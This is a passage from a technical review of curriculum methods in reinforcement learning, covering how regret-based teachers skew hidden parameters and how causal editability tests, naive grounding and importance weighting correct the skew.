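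Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found the same bias towards success in a robot navigation simulator. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with the agent's success rate. The correlation was 0.61 for maximum Monte Carlo and 0.51 for positive value loss. They concluded that these scores follow success rather than regret, so agents spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. They suspect the cause is poor prediction by the agent, which sees very little of its surroundings. If a hidden condition lowers the success rate, this bias would make it rarer in training.

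### Dispersion, learnability and newer estimates

Korshunova and colleagues tried scoring levels by the spread of returns over repeated attempts at the same level, instead of by prediction errors. They measured the spread over 12 extra episodes per level, using either the standard deviation or the standard deviation divided by the mean. This helps in the corridor because the goal is always at the same end of a given level, so an agent with a settled plan gets the same return every time and the level scores zero.

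The results on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, were mixed. In six games that give a single reward for finishing, the new scores matched or beat value loss. In Caveflyer, optional targets along the way add to the spread and make it uninformative. Dividing by the mean worked particularly badly in Plunder, perhaps because it favoured levels too hard for a beginner. Over all 16 games there was no improvement. Choosing the better measure for each game after seeing the results did help, but a designer cannot do that in advance. Korshunova and colleagues also say that the spread does not solve the problem of random rewards.

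Learnability, p(1 − p) for a success rate p, also measures spread, since it is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1. Rutherford and colleagues justify it by reading p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The second reading fails when an agent has to guess a coin flip. The agent succeeds half the time, so the level gets the highest possible score, 0.25, although no agent could do better. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit the score to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

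Choosing levels by learnability can cause CICS when the rate of ice is hidden. Suppose a driver finishes 95 per cent of dry tracks, 50 per cent of moderately icy ones and 5 per cent of very icy ones, and that the simulator draws new ice for every attempt. The learnability scores are about 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, so the curriculum fills up with moderately icy tracks, even if the driver already handles them as well as anyone could. *Dreaming in Code*, which uses a language model to write new levels as programs, can have this problem because its levels change layout in each episode, so their success rates reflect luck as well as skill.

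Fixing the ice as part of each level removes that noise from the score, but it also lets the teacher select levels by where the ice is. In the fruit task, where each level fixes the correct fruit, learnability causes no skew as long as the agent always reaches the fruit. An agent that eats the apple with probability a then scores a(1 − a) on both apple and banana levels. But if trouble with doors keeps the agent from reaching the last room half the time, and it eats the banana on nine visits out of ten, it succeeds on 45 per cent of banana levels and 5 per cent of apple levels. The scores are then about 0.25 and 0.05, so a teacher that keeps only the top scores would keep mostly banana levels because of a problem with doors that is unrelated to fruit.

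More recently, researchers have mostly tried to improve the estimates for deterministic tasks. Monette and colleagues extend learnability to returns of any size. Their score is the standard deviation of the returns on a level, reduced if the level's average return is far from the overall average. They describe it as a score for deterministic settings.

Mead and colleagues expect hard levels to give the agent lower returns than it predicted. Their score, maximised negative advantage, is the highest total return the agent predicted at any point in an episode minus the total return it received. They set the score to zero for levels the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible ones. In a deterministic environment with exact predictions, the score cannot exceed the true regret, because the agent could repeat its steps up to the point where it predicted the highest return and continue from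 there.

That argument fails when parameters are hidden, because the prediction is an average over all the levels the agent might be on and may be far too high for the actual one. In a curriculum with q = 0.3, the banana-eating agent predicts a return of 7, so an apple level scores 7 although the true regret is 3. Switching from positive value loss, which is high after good luck, to this score, which is high after bad luck, may reverse a skew instead of removing it. Mead and colleagues found that training with the new score produced better agents in mazes, including mazes with a locked door and a key, but they did not measure the odds of a hidden condition.

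*TRACED* (2025) adds a term for transition mismatch to positive value loss, and includes a proof that the right weight on this term tightens the worst-case error in estimated regret. The formula does not separate mismatch that practice could remove from mismatch due to chance, so unpredictable ice might keep the score high indefinitely. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared size of the change that a level causes in the policy's parameters. If each update followed the true gradient, this would be proportional to the improvement. But when outcomes depend on chance, a lucky banana pushes the policy one way and an unlucky one pushes it back. These changes roughly cancel, but their squares add up, so the level can look productive for as long as the agent's choices still vary.

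Any of these scores can be checked for sensitivity to luck by freezing the policy and scoring each of a sample of new levels about twenty times. If repeated scores for one level differ as much as scores for different levels, the ranking is mostly noise. A clear difference between the average scores for each hidden value then shows which value the teacher is about to over-sample. In an ordinary log, the usual sign of sensitivity to luck is a group of levels whose scores stay high long after the agent's returns on them have stopped improving.

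### Irreducible regret

Even a teacher that measures regret exactly can keep choosing levels from which the agent has nothing more to learn. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with T-mazes, in which the agent must turn left or right to reach a goal it cannot see. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. Left-goal and right-goal mazes look identical, so the agent can only guess. Guessing gets an average reward of 0, while the best policy for each maze gets 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which the agent can learn to solve. Their reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so their regret is never more than 0.9.

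At equilibrium, the teacher therefore alternates between left-goal and right-goal T-mazes and drops the ordinary mazes. The agent's policy may fail every ordinary maze and still be a minimax regret policy, since its largest regret over all levels is 1 whether or not it solves them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

The fruit task would have the same problem if the designer added a perfect sign to some of its levels. An agent that ignored the sign and kept eating the apple with probability 3/13 would have a regret of 30/13 on levels with or without a sign. Its largest regret would be no higher than before, so the minimax regret criterion would give it no incentive to learn to read the sign.

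Beukman and colleagues confirmed the effect with PLR⊥, using exact regret as its score. Half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, but soon almost all of the replayed levels were, and the agent did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In a second experiment, half of the generated levels were "blindfold" mazes, in which the agent received a blank observation. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on these levels. The agent still solved many of the test mazes when given normal observations, so losing the useful levels does not always ruin a policy.

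### How ReMiDi brings the lost levels back

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), solves a series of games, each with fewer levels than the one before.

1. The first teacher and the agent play the usual regret game until they reach equilibrium.
2. The algorithm fixes the agent's behaviour after every history that can occur on the levels the first teacher used.
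3. A second teacher looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels. The agent trains against it but may change its behaviour only after histories that are not yet fixed.
4. The algorithm then fixes those histories as well and starts another teacher. In theory, this continues until some teacher has used every level.

In the T-maze example, the first game determines how the agent guesses between left and right. The second teacher cannot choose T-mazes, so it chooses ordinary mazes, which look different, and the agent learns to solve them. Beukman and colleagues proved that each round leaves the agent's regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the others.

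The working version runs PLR⊥ for a fixed number of iterations, assumes that this is close enough to equilibrium, and then starts a new store of levels. The maze experiments used four stores. To decide whether a new level is different, the algorithm also performs the agent's actions on the earlier stored levels and compares the observations. It rejects the level if the observations match those from an earlier level from start to finish. If they differ from some point on, the agent trains only on the part after that point. This comparison is straightforward only when the simulator is deterministic. If outcomes are random, a designer can make the simulator's random seed part of the level, which makes each level deterministic, or train a model to estimate the probability of each history.

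In the lever game, one of 64 levers is correct, and the teacher decides whether the agent can see which. The reward is 1 or −1 if the answer is visible and 10 or −10 if it is hidden. Guessing a hidden answer has an average regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a visible answer is at most 2. PLR⊥ therefore trained almost exclusively on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when the answer was visible. The ReMiDi agent always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible. Both agents guessed hidden answers correctly about one time in 64, the best possible rate.

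In the robotics simulator Brax, the teacher could choose between a walking task with disturbances and a task in which the robot had to guess the sign of one action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. Beukman and colleagues then tested undisturbed walking with four simulated bodies. They also tried a teacher that looked for the lowest returns.

| Body | PLR⊥ | Lowest-return teacher | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
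| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The gaps are large, but these tasks also gave large rewards for guessing. Beukman and colleagues designed them to have irreducible regret, and acknowledge that it "has not been a major problem" in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that in many of those benchmarks, one policy can do well on every level, so no regret is irreducible. The other is that the usual regret estimates are inaccurate enough to draw the teacher away from levels with irreducible regret. If so, better estimates could make the problem more common.

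ReMiDi does not give the agent the right odds, because it fixes the response to indistinguishable levels in the first round, when the agent learns the minimax regret policy. In the fruit task, the agent would still eat the apple with probability 3/13 whatever the true rate. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy is consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but their proof uses the priors that the successive teachers arrive at. ReMiDi addresses missing levels, and a designer who knows the true distribution needs another method to correct the odds.

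### The shared-support objection

Jiang and colleagues propose correcting CICS with SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which recalculates the outcome of each training step using the true probabilities. Its theory assumes that the curriculum and the true distribution have the same support. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising teacher may violate this assumption by putting all its probability on levels with irreducible regret. If the teacher offered only T-mazes, for example, recalculating their outcomes would teach the agent nothing about ordinary mazes.

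Jiang and colleagues had already stated the assumption and warned that an agent may act badly for any value the curriculum leaves out, so the disagreement is about how often the assumption holds. The T-maze, lever and Brax results show that the assumption can nearly fail with exact regret and suitable rewards. There is less reason to expect this when the agent can eventually do well on every level, or when the score tracks success.

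A parameter value that occurs in one training level out of 10,000 is technically in the support, but the agent will hardly learn from it. PLR⊥ gives extra weight to levels it has not replayed recently, but this does not bring back a missing value, because it applies only to levels already in the store. If the store is full and one kind of level always scores lower than the levels in it, the algorithm discards each new example of that kind that appears.

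The agent played each of those discarded levels once for scoring, so the log already contains its results on the kinds of level the teacher has dropped. The pattern to look for is a store that becomes less varied while its average regret plateaus well above zero, and flat or falling returns on some kinds of new level. A count of training steps for each hidden value, and for each type of level the agent can recognise, shows how little practice the agent has had with each.

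Several methods are designed to limit the loss of support. In Monette and colleagues' theoretical analysis, every level in a fixed set keeps a minimum probability, but their practical version replaces low-scoring levels with new ones, so a kind of level can still disappear from the set. Rutherford and colleagues' method takes half of each training batch from the most learnable levels and, by default, draws the other half at random. *Dreaming in Code* reserves 20 per cent of all simulation for the environment the agent is meant to master.

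These measures ensure that the agent gets some practice with every value the generator or the real environment produces, but they only partly correct a wrong prior. Suppose the true rate of apple levels is 0.7 and the curriculum's rate is 0.8. If 20 per cent of training uses the true rate, the overall rate is 0.78, which is above the threshold of 0.77, so the agent still learns to eat the apple.

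## Choosing which parameters the curriculum may vary

Before training, a designer can also guard against the shift by deciding which parameters the teacher may set. Curriculum methods usually describe a task by a list of adjustable parameters. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives goal locations, maze layouts and physical properties as examples. Some of these, such as surface friction, are often hidden from the agent.

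*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a test that sorts such settings using only a causal diagram, without training runs or probabilities.

### Painting the box yellow

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. Li and colleagues' version has one box, which changes colour at random at every step. A hidden cause U sets both the colour and the reward. Pushing the box onto the goal gives a reward of 10 when it is yellow, which happens a quarter of the time, and −10 when it is blue. Any other step gives −0.1. An agent next to the goal should therefore wait for yellow, which takes three steps on average, and then push, for a total of about 9.7.

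Now suppose that a teacher tries to simplify the game by painting the box permanently yellow. The paint has no effect on U, so the average reward for a push is

¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−10) = −5

Painting the box blue also changes the reward for pushing it to −5. Waiting reduces the reward by only 0.1 per step, so the agent learns never to push. It still never pushes in the real game, where pushing a yellow box always gives a reward of 10.

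### Causal diagrams and d-separation

A causal diagram has a node for each variable. An arrow runs from A to B if the mechanism that sets B uses A as an input, and a two-headed arrow joins two variables that share a hidden influence (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*). In coloured Sokoban, the colour and the reward share the hidden influence U. The paths are easier to follow if we draw U as its own node, with one arrow to the colour and one to the reward.

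D-separation is a way of reading from the diagram whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another, given what one already knows. It looks at every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, define it with three patterns:

- **Chain, A → B → C.** Rain makes the road wet, and a wet road lengthens the braking distance. For someone who already knows how wet the road is, news of the rain adds nothing about braking. Knowing B blocks the path.
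- **Fork, A ← B → C.** A cold night puts frost on the windscreen and ice on the road. Frost suggests ice, but not to someone who already knows how cold the night was. Knowing B blocks this path too.
- **Collider, A → B ← C.** A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. Normally one says nothing about the other. But if the car won't start and the tank turns out to be full, a flat battery becomes more likely. Here the path is blocked until one learns B, or something that B causes.

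Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent given the known variables, whatever the model's probabilities.

### The editability condition

To test a variable, the designer adds a node E to the diagram, with an arrow into that variable. E stands for the teacher's edit, meaning any change to how the simulator sets the variable. The variable is editable for a given action if

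E ⊥ Y | S, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is d-separated from". Y is every later reward that the action can affect, S is the agent's inputs when it acts, and X is the action. For an agent with memory, S is the history τ. The condition requires that, once we know what the agent saw and did, learning whether the teacher made the edit does not help us predict the later rewards. Li and colleagues proved that, when this condition holds, the best rule for choosing that action is the same in training as in the real task for every input that can occur in both.

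The starting positions of the agent and the box pass the test. They affect later rewards only through later positions, and the agent always sees the current positions. The colour fails because it is a collider on the path E → colour ← U → reward, and the path opens when the agent sees the colour. A yellow box means that U is favourable, unless the curriculum has changed the box's colour.

If the agent were colour-blind, the collider would stay blocked and varying the paint would do no harm. Adding a sensor can make a previously safe parameter unsafe to vary, as with the sign in the fruit task.

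A variable can also be editable for some actions and not for others. If the teacher changes a variable that the agent first sees at step 10, it may be editable for actions from step 10 onwards but not for the action at step 5, when the agent still has to guess its value. Li and colleagues note that all state variables are editable if the agent observes everything that directly affects the reward. For edits partway through an episode, this applies only to actions from that point on.

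### Finding the largest safe set

Li and colleagues' algorithm, FINDMAXEDIT, applies the test to a whole diagram for a chosen set of actions:

1. Take each variable in turn, leaving out actions and rewards.
2. Attach E to the variable and check d-separation for each action in the set.
3. Discard the variable at the first failure. If it passes for every action, add it to the editable set.

Each variable passes or fails independently of the others, so the order of checking does not matter and there is only one largest set. The teacher may vary any subset of it.

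For a diagram with n nodes and m arrows, one d-separation check takes time proportional to n + m. Li and colleagues give the total for d actions as O(d(n + m)) in their main text and O(dn²) in a table. The first figure seems to leave out the loop over variables. Including it gives O(dn(n + m)), which agrees with the table if m grows in proportion to n. A task with 100 steps and five variables per step might have 500 nodes and 1,500 arrows, so the algorithm would need at most about 100 million elementary operations, far fewer than training needs.

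In some tasks, the agent's inputs at each step contain everything relevant from earlier steps. Li and colleagues call these tasks soluble. In a soluble task, a variable that is editable for one action is also editable for all later ones, so checking the earliest action is enough.

### Broken cues and shifted frequencies

The fault in the fruit task was that the curriculum changed the prior. Paint leaves U at its true frequency but changes the likelihood of seeing yellow, so the colour is no longer evidence about U. If we treat paint as a parameter whose real value is always "none", the painted tasks are levels that never occur in use.

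Changing U's frequency can also do harm in Sokoban if the colour is only as reliable as the 80 per cent sign in the fruit task. Pushing a yellow box then earns an average of 1.4 at the true rate, but loses an average of 3.8 if the curriculum makes U favourable in only a tenth of cases.

The editability condition detects both faults. Changing the frequency creates the path E → U → reward, which is open because the agent cannot see U. Paint creates a path through the colour, which is open because the agent can see the colour.

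The two faults need different repairs. For the painted box, either the teacher must not vary the colour, or the simulator must draw U from its true distribution given the colour shown. Restoring the true overall frequency of U would not help, because that frequency never changed.

### Experiments with four curriculum generators

Li and colleagues tested four existing methods: ordinary PLR; ALP-GMM, which favours tasks where the agent's results are changing fastest; Goal-GAN, which generates goals of intermediate difficulty; and Currot, which gradually moves the mix of tasks towards the target. They ran each in its original form and in a causal version, which could not change variables that failed the test.

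In coloured Sokoban, the original methods could change the starting positions and the colour of the box. In Button Maze, they could change the agent's starting position and the colour of the goal. The causal versions could not change the colour in either game. In Button Maze, pressing a button turns the goal green, and stepping on the goal then earns a reward. Before that, the goal blinks red and green at random, and stepping on it earns 1 a fifth of the time and loses 1 otherwise, an average of −0.6.

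Over five random seeds, agents trained with the original methods failed in both games. Agents trained with the causal versions learned to play well and did better than agents trained directly on the target task. The same happened in a third game, a continuous-movement version of Button Maze. At ICLR, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024) showed videos of two Sokoban agents, one trained with the original Currot and one with the causal version. The first avoids pushing the box, while the second pushes the yellow box to the target.

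The original methods proposed misaligned tasks, in which a colour had been altered, 66 to 69 per cent of the time in Sokoban and 87 to 90 per cent in Button Maze. The remaining third of the Sokoban tasks were aligned, but they were too few to teach the right rule. If half the recoloured boxes are yellow and the agent spends equal time in every task, pushing a yellow box earns a negative reward on average once more than half the tasks are misaligned, and the average is −2.1 when 68 per cent are.

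Li and colleagues designed these games to contain the fault, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. Their Sokoban agents also saw only the current image. An agent with memory would probably suffer less from the same curriculum, because it could notice that a box had just changed from blue to yellow, which a painted box never does, and push it safely.

### Safe tasks in the wrong order

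A teacher can also do damage with tasks that each pass the test for some action. Li and colleagues give an abstract example with two moves, which we can describe as a card game. The card shows 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. On the first move, the agent sees the card and earns 0.5 for naming the opposite value. On the second move, it no longer sees the card and earns 1 for naming its actual value, but only if a gate is open. The agent can see whether the gate is open, which happens at random half the time. The best plan is to name the opposite value first and then guess 0, for an average of 0.95.

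The curriculum has two training tasks. In Task A, the card shows 1 nine times in ten. This is safe for the first move, when the agent can see the card, but on the second move the agent learns to guess 1. This is curriculum-induced covariate shift, since only the frequency of a hidden value has changed. Task B doesn't change the card, but it makes the gate open exactly when the agent's first move is 0. This is safe for the second move, but the agent learns to play 0 on the first move whatever the card shows, because the open gate is worth more.

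After task A, the agent earns an average of 0.55 in the real game. Task B corrects its second move but spoils the first, so the average drops to 0.50. Alternating the tasks does not help, because each one overwrites a rule the agent learned from the other, an effect Li and colleagues call policy overwriting.

The effect of the order is clearer if the agent can remember the card, so that it can always name the right value on the second move. Task A is then safe for both moves, but task B is still safe only for the second.

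| Average return in the real game | Agent forgets the card | Agent remembers the card |
|---|---|---|
| Task A last | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Task B last | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Best possible | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The agent with memory does perfectly if it trains on B and then A, but not if it trains on A and then B. This fits Li and colleagues' condition for soluble tasks, which requires each new training task to be safe for every action that the previous one was safe for, and allows it to be safe for more. A curriculum that meets this condition is causally aligned, meaning the agent keeps the correct rules it has learned. Their algorithm FINDCAUSALCURRICULUM builds such a curriculum by working backwards from the last action. In Sokoban, it starts with the agent and the box close to the goal and gradually moves them further away.

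The example assumes that the agent masters each task before the next one begins. PLR⊥ has no such order because it mixes old and new levels. With a replay method, the simplest way to avoid the problem is to let the teacher vary only parameters that are safe for every action.

### Track shape, rain and ice

In a driving simulator, the track shape, the rain, the ice and the car's speed can all affect the chance of a crash. The agent has to choose the speed using a camera that shows the rain and the road ahead but not the ice.

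| Parameter | Path from the edit to later rewards | May the teacher vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Track shape, agent has the whole map | Edit → shape → reward; blocked, because the agent knows the shape | Yes |
| Track shape, camera shows only the next bend | Edit → later bends → reward; open until those bends come into view | Only for actions after that |
| Rain, unrelated to ice | Edit → rain → reward; blocked, because the agent sees the rain | Yes |
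| Rain, when temperature affects both rain and ice | Edit → rain ← temperature → ice → reward; open, because the agent sees the rain | Not by itself |
| Ice | Edit → ice → reward; open | No |

These answers assume that rain lasts the whole episode. If rain can start halfway round the track, the agent has to guess beforehand whether it will, and rain fails the test for actions taken before it starts.

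The case with temperature is like that of the painted box. Suppose one day in five is cold and half of all cold days bring ice, whether or not it rains, while mild days bring none. If it rains on 10 per cent of cold days and 40 per cent of mild ones, rain is a sign of mild weather, and the chance of ice on a rainy day is only 3 per cent. A teacher that sets rain regardless of temperature raises that chance to 10 per cent and lowers the chance of ice on a dry day from 14 per cent to 10. The agent may learn to drive too slowly in the rain and too fast on dry roads, even though the overall amount of ice is correct.

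The table also assumes that the teacher leaves everything else as it is in the real task. PLR⊥ does not, because it replays each stored track with the same ice. To let PLR⊥ choose the track, a designer has to store the track without the ice and have the simulator draw new ice for each episode.

### Limits of the test

The designer has to know the diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues say it can come from a standard template, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that learns the structure from data. With a simulator, the code is a good source because it shows which variables each function uses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be hard to apply if this knowledge is missing or wrong. When in doubt, it is better to include an arrow, because an unnecessary one can only make the test stricter, while a missing one may let an unsafe parameter through.

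The guarantee covers only inputs that occur both in training and in use, so passing the test does not let the teacher leave out a condition such as rain entirely.

Failing the test does not prove that a parameter is harmful either. In the original Sokoban game, the colour reveals U perfectly, so the teacher could change U's frequency without affecting the best policy. U still fails because d-separation depends only on the arrows, not on how accurate the colour is. As Hammond and colleagues explain, two variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one model with the same diagram, but not necessarily in all of them.

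*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) uses nearly the same test to find which variables' probabilities can affect a decision. The test never misses a relevant variable, and every variable it flags would matter under some probabilities and payoffs. The graph alone therefore can't show that a flagged parameter is safe to vary; the designer also needs the actual probabilities and payoffs. The designer can use these to compare the best policies at the true rates and at the curriculum's rates, or can stop the teacher from varying the parameter and draw it from its true distribution.

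## Resampling or reweighting toward the true distribution

The designer can have the simulator draw the ice at its true rate instead of letting the teacher control it. Or the teacher can keep control while the training algorithm weights each episode to cancel the skew. Both corrections are meant to produce the policy that does best on average in real use. They differ in how much practice the agent gets with rare conditions and in what the designer needs to know.

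### Naive grounding

Under naive grounding, the teacher chooses only the visible part of a level, which we can call v, and the simulator draws the hidden parameters θ′. With PLR⊥, it works as follows:

1. The level store keeps v, such as the layout of the rooms, and leaves out θ′.
2. Each time the agent plays a level, new or replayed, the simulator draws θ′ afresh from the true distribution P̄. If θ′ depends on v in reality, as when mountain roads have more ice, it draws from P̄(θ′ | v).
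3. The agent plays the episode. The algorithm scores v and, on a replayed level, updates the policy.

The fresh draw in step 2 is essential, because storing the ice with the track would let the algorithm skew it again.

The correction works because the teacher's preferences drop out of the agent's inference. For a history τ that reveals v,

P(θ′ | τ) ∝ P̄(θ′ | v) · P̃(τ | θ′, v)

The right-hand side does not depend on how often the teacher chooses v, so the posterior is the true one. In Jiang and colleagues' single-step version, the expected reward and next state after any history match those under P̄. Any part of the level the agent cannot yet see, such as a later bend, belongs in θ′.

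As a side effect, scores become noisier, because the same v comes with a different θ′ on each visit. In the fruit task, an agent that always eats the banana can get a positive value loss of 7 on one visit to a set of rooms and 0 on the next. Averaging the score over several draws reduces this noise but takes more simulation.

Jiang and colleagues argue that naive grounding is enough when θ′ cannot affect the history before the last step. In the fruit task, the rooms and doors are the same whichever fruit is correct. Selecting levels by their correct fruit would teach the agent no extra skill, so the agent only needs training in which each fruit is correct with its true probability.

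### The Stochastic Fruit Choice experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested this in Stochastic Fruit Choice, which they built on the video game NetHack. A locked door may take several kicks to open, and kicking a wall by mistake reduces the agent's health and can eventually kill it. The agent has 250 steps to reach the last of up to eight rooms and eat a fruit. At the true rate of 0.7, the best policy is to eat the banana every time, which gives an average return of 3.0.

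The experiment compared DR, PLR⊥, and PLR⊥ with naive grounding. Each method was trained for 200 million steps in ten separate runs. DR drew its levels from the true distribution.

| Method | Share of apple levels in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.7 | Return levelled off near 1.0 |
| PLR⊥ | Swung widely | Lowest return of the three |
| PLR⊥ with naive grounding | 0.7 | Ate the banana whenever it solved a level |

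An agent that always chose the banana but reached it only a third of the time would earn a return of 1.0. DR had the right odds, but its random levels did not build the skills needed to cross many rooms. The grounded curriculum used the same odds but could add rooms as the agent improved, and its agent solved levels with more rooms in the final test. The gap between these two methods therefore reflects the benefit of choosing the rooms. The two versions of PLR⊥ differed only in what controlled the fruit, so the gap between them measures the harm from CICS.

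Naive grounding helped less when the apple was correct on 50 or 30 per cent of levels, where PLR⊥ had done less damage. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding in this task because which fruit is correct affects only the final reward.

### Rare conditions stay rare

Naive grounding has a drawback when the agent needs practice with a rare value of θ′. In the black-ice simulator, each track's ice rate q comes from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with mean 1/16. The probability that q exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁵.

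| Ice rate above | Share of tracks |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 28 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 930,000 |

With naive grounding, the driver meets icy tracks exactly as often as they occur in the true distribution, because the teacher can choose sharper bends but not more ice. The driver would need about two million training episodes to practise on a thousand tracks with an ice rate above 0.4.

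Jiang and colleagues warn that such a driver may be the best on average and still be unsafe on ice. In their driving tests, naive grounding did as well as SAMPLR at the true ice rates but worse on tracks with much more ice.

### Importance weights

Importance weighting lets the teacher choose icy tracks as often as it likes and corrects for this in the policy update. If J(θ′) is the policy's return when the hidden parameter is θ′, its average return in real use is

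Σ P̄(θ′) · J(θ′) = Σ P(θ′) · [P̄(θ′) / P(θ′)] · J(θ′)

The right-hand side is an average over training episodes, with each return multiplied by the weight w(θ′) = P̄(θ′) / P(θ′). The same rewriting works for the gradient of the return, so the algorithm multiplies each episode's contribution to the policy update by w.

Suppose one day in sixteen is icy in reality, but half the training days are. A dry day then has a weight of (15/16) / (1/2) = 1.875, and an icy day has a weight of (1/16) / (1/2) = 0.125. With some invented returns for fast and slow driving, the weights change which policy looks better:

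| | Dry day | Icy day | Plain training average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −40 | −15 | 6.9 |
| Slow | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5.8 |

Adding weights changes the agent's learned policy from driving slowly every day to driving fast, which is the better choice at the true rate.

A single weight w per episode also corrects what the agent infers about the hidden value during the episode. Episodes with hidden value θ′ and history τ occur in training in proportion to P(θ′) · P̃(τ | θ′). Multiplying by w replaces P(θ′) with P̄(θ′), which gives the true posterior after every history.

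However, the weight must depend on the visible part of the level. In the earlier example, the apple is correct on 90 per cent of long levels and 50 per cent of short ones, while the true rate is 70 per cent for both. The overall rate is already 70 per cent, so weights based on it would all equal 1 and correct nothing. The ratio P̄(θ′ | v) / P(θ′ | v) gives apple and banana weights of 0.78 and 3 on long levels, and 1.4 and 0.6 on short ones.

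A designer can calculate P, which PLR⊥ does not output directly, by adding up the replay probabilities of all stored levels with a given hidden value. If three stored tracks have replay probabilities of 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31 and only the second is dry, the chance of ice is 0.72, and the weights are 0.09 for ice and 3.3 for dry. These weights soon go out of date as the mix of levels changes, so the algorithm has to calculate them from the replay probabilities at the moment it selects the level.

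### The cost in noise

Unequal weights make the average noisier, because a few episodes count for more than the rest. The effective sample size measures this loss. As a fraction of the episodes played, it is 1 / E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight in training. For the icy days,

E[w²] = ½ × 1.875² + ½ × 0.125² = 1.77

so the effective sample is 57 per cent of the nominal one. A thousand weighted episodes are worth about 570 from the true distribution, provided that returns vary about equally on dry and icy days. Alternatively, the algorithm could discard episodes at random until the proportions are right. Keeping every dry day and one icy day in fifteen would leave 53 per cent of the episodes.

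The loss of effective sample size grows quickly with the number of hidden parameters. Suppose each tile of a track has ice independently with probability 1/16, and the curriculum doubles this to 1/8. For a single tile, E[w²] is only 1.036. But the weights of separate tiles multiply, so on a track of 100 tiles the effective sample size falls to 1.036⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent, of the actual sample size. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of learning from previously collected data, describes the same exponential growth in variance when a method multiplies weights over successive time steps. Letting the teacher choose only the overall ice rate and having the simulator place the ice afresh can limit the problem, because a single ratio then covers the whole track.

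There is no universal minimum for the effective sample size, but *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reference point. It examines weights that correct for training a language model on text from a slightly outdated copy of itself. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11 of training, the same step at which the correction began to fail. By step 30, the error had grown to 152 times its normal level. The algorithm contributed to the problem by truncating extreme weights, which biases the result. The threshold of one half may not carry over to environment parameters, because the mismatch in that study comes from the model's own outputs, but an effective sample size below it is a reason to look closely at the weights.

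### Values the curriculum seldom or never samples

If P(θ′) is zero, the weight P̄(θ′) / P(θ′) is undefined, and using a large number instead does not help because there are no episodes with θ′ to reweight. Suppose the curriculum has no icy days. The dry days get a weight of 15/16, and the weighted sum contains only the dry part of the real average, so the agent gets no information about driving on ice.

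Very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. If ice occurs on one training day in 1,600 instead of the true one in 16, its weight is 100 and the effective sample size is 14 per cent of the actual one. More than half of 1,000-episode batches would have no icy day, and an occasional batch would have two or three with a large influence. The average weight should be close to 1 over a long stretch of training, and a lower value suggests that part of the true distribution is missing.

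A regret-seeking teacher can push the weights to such extremes. In the fruit task without weights, the teacher switches between apple and banana levels whenever the agent switches fruit. An agent trained with the correct weights keeps eating the banana, as it should, so its regret on apple levels stays at 3 and a teacher that uses exact regret keeps choosing them. Once 99 per cent of training levels are apple levels, each banana level has a weight of 30, and the effective sample size is about 11 per cent of the actual one. A teacher that used positive value loss as the score would keep choosing banana levels instead.

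To prevent this, the designer can draw a fixed fraction ε of the training levels from the true distribution and compute the weights for the whole mixture:

w(θ′) = P̄(θ′) / [(1 − ε) · P(θ′) + ε · P̄(θ′)]

No weight can then exceed 1/ε, so with ε = 0.2 the largest possible weight is 5. Even if the teacher chose only apple levels, the effective sample size in the fruit task would still be about 49 per cent of the actual sample size. Unlike truncation, the mixture introduces no bias, because the weights match the distribution the agent trains on. It also gives every value in the true distribution some probability. Mixing in true levels without weights only partly corrects the agent's odds, as we saw earlier.

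### OFFER

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, used importance weights to help an agent learn about rare but costly events, such as winds that can crash a helicopter. Their method, off-environment reinforcement learning, alternates between two updates:

1. The agent plays an episode with environment variables drawn from a proposal distribution, which has the same role as the curriculum distribution P. The algorithm multiplies the policy update by the ratio of the episode's true probability to its probability under the proposal.
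2. The algorithm adjusts the proposal to reduce the variance of the weighted policy updates.

OFFER's teacher thus searches for conditions that make the policy gradient less noisy, rather than conditions with high regret. Ciosek and Whiteson proved that the policy converges to a local optimum for the true distribution under certain assumptions, including that the proposal gives every possibility a nonzero probability. A badly chosen proposal only slows convergence. Rare events can produce much larger gradients than common ones, so the method sets a separate learning rate for each policy parameter.

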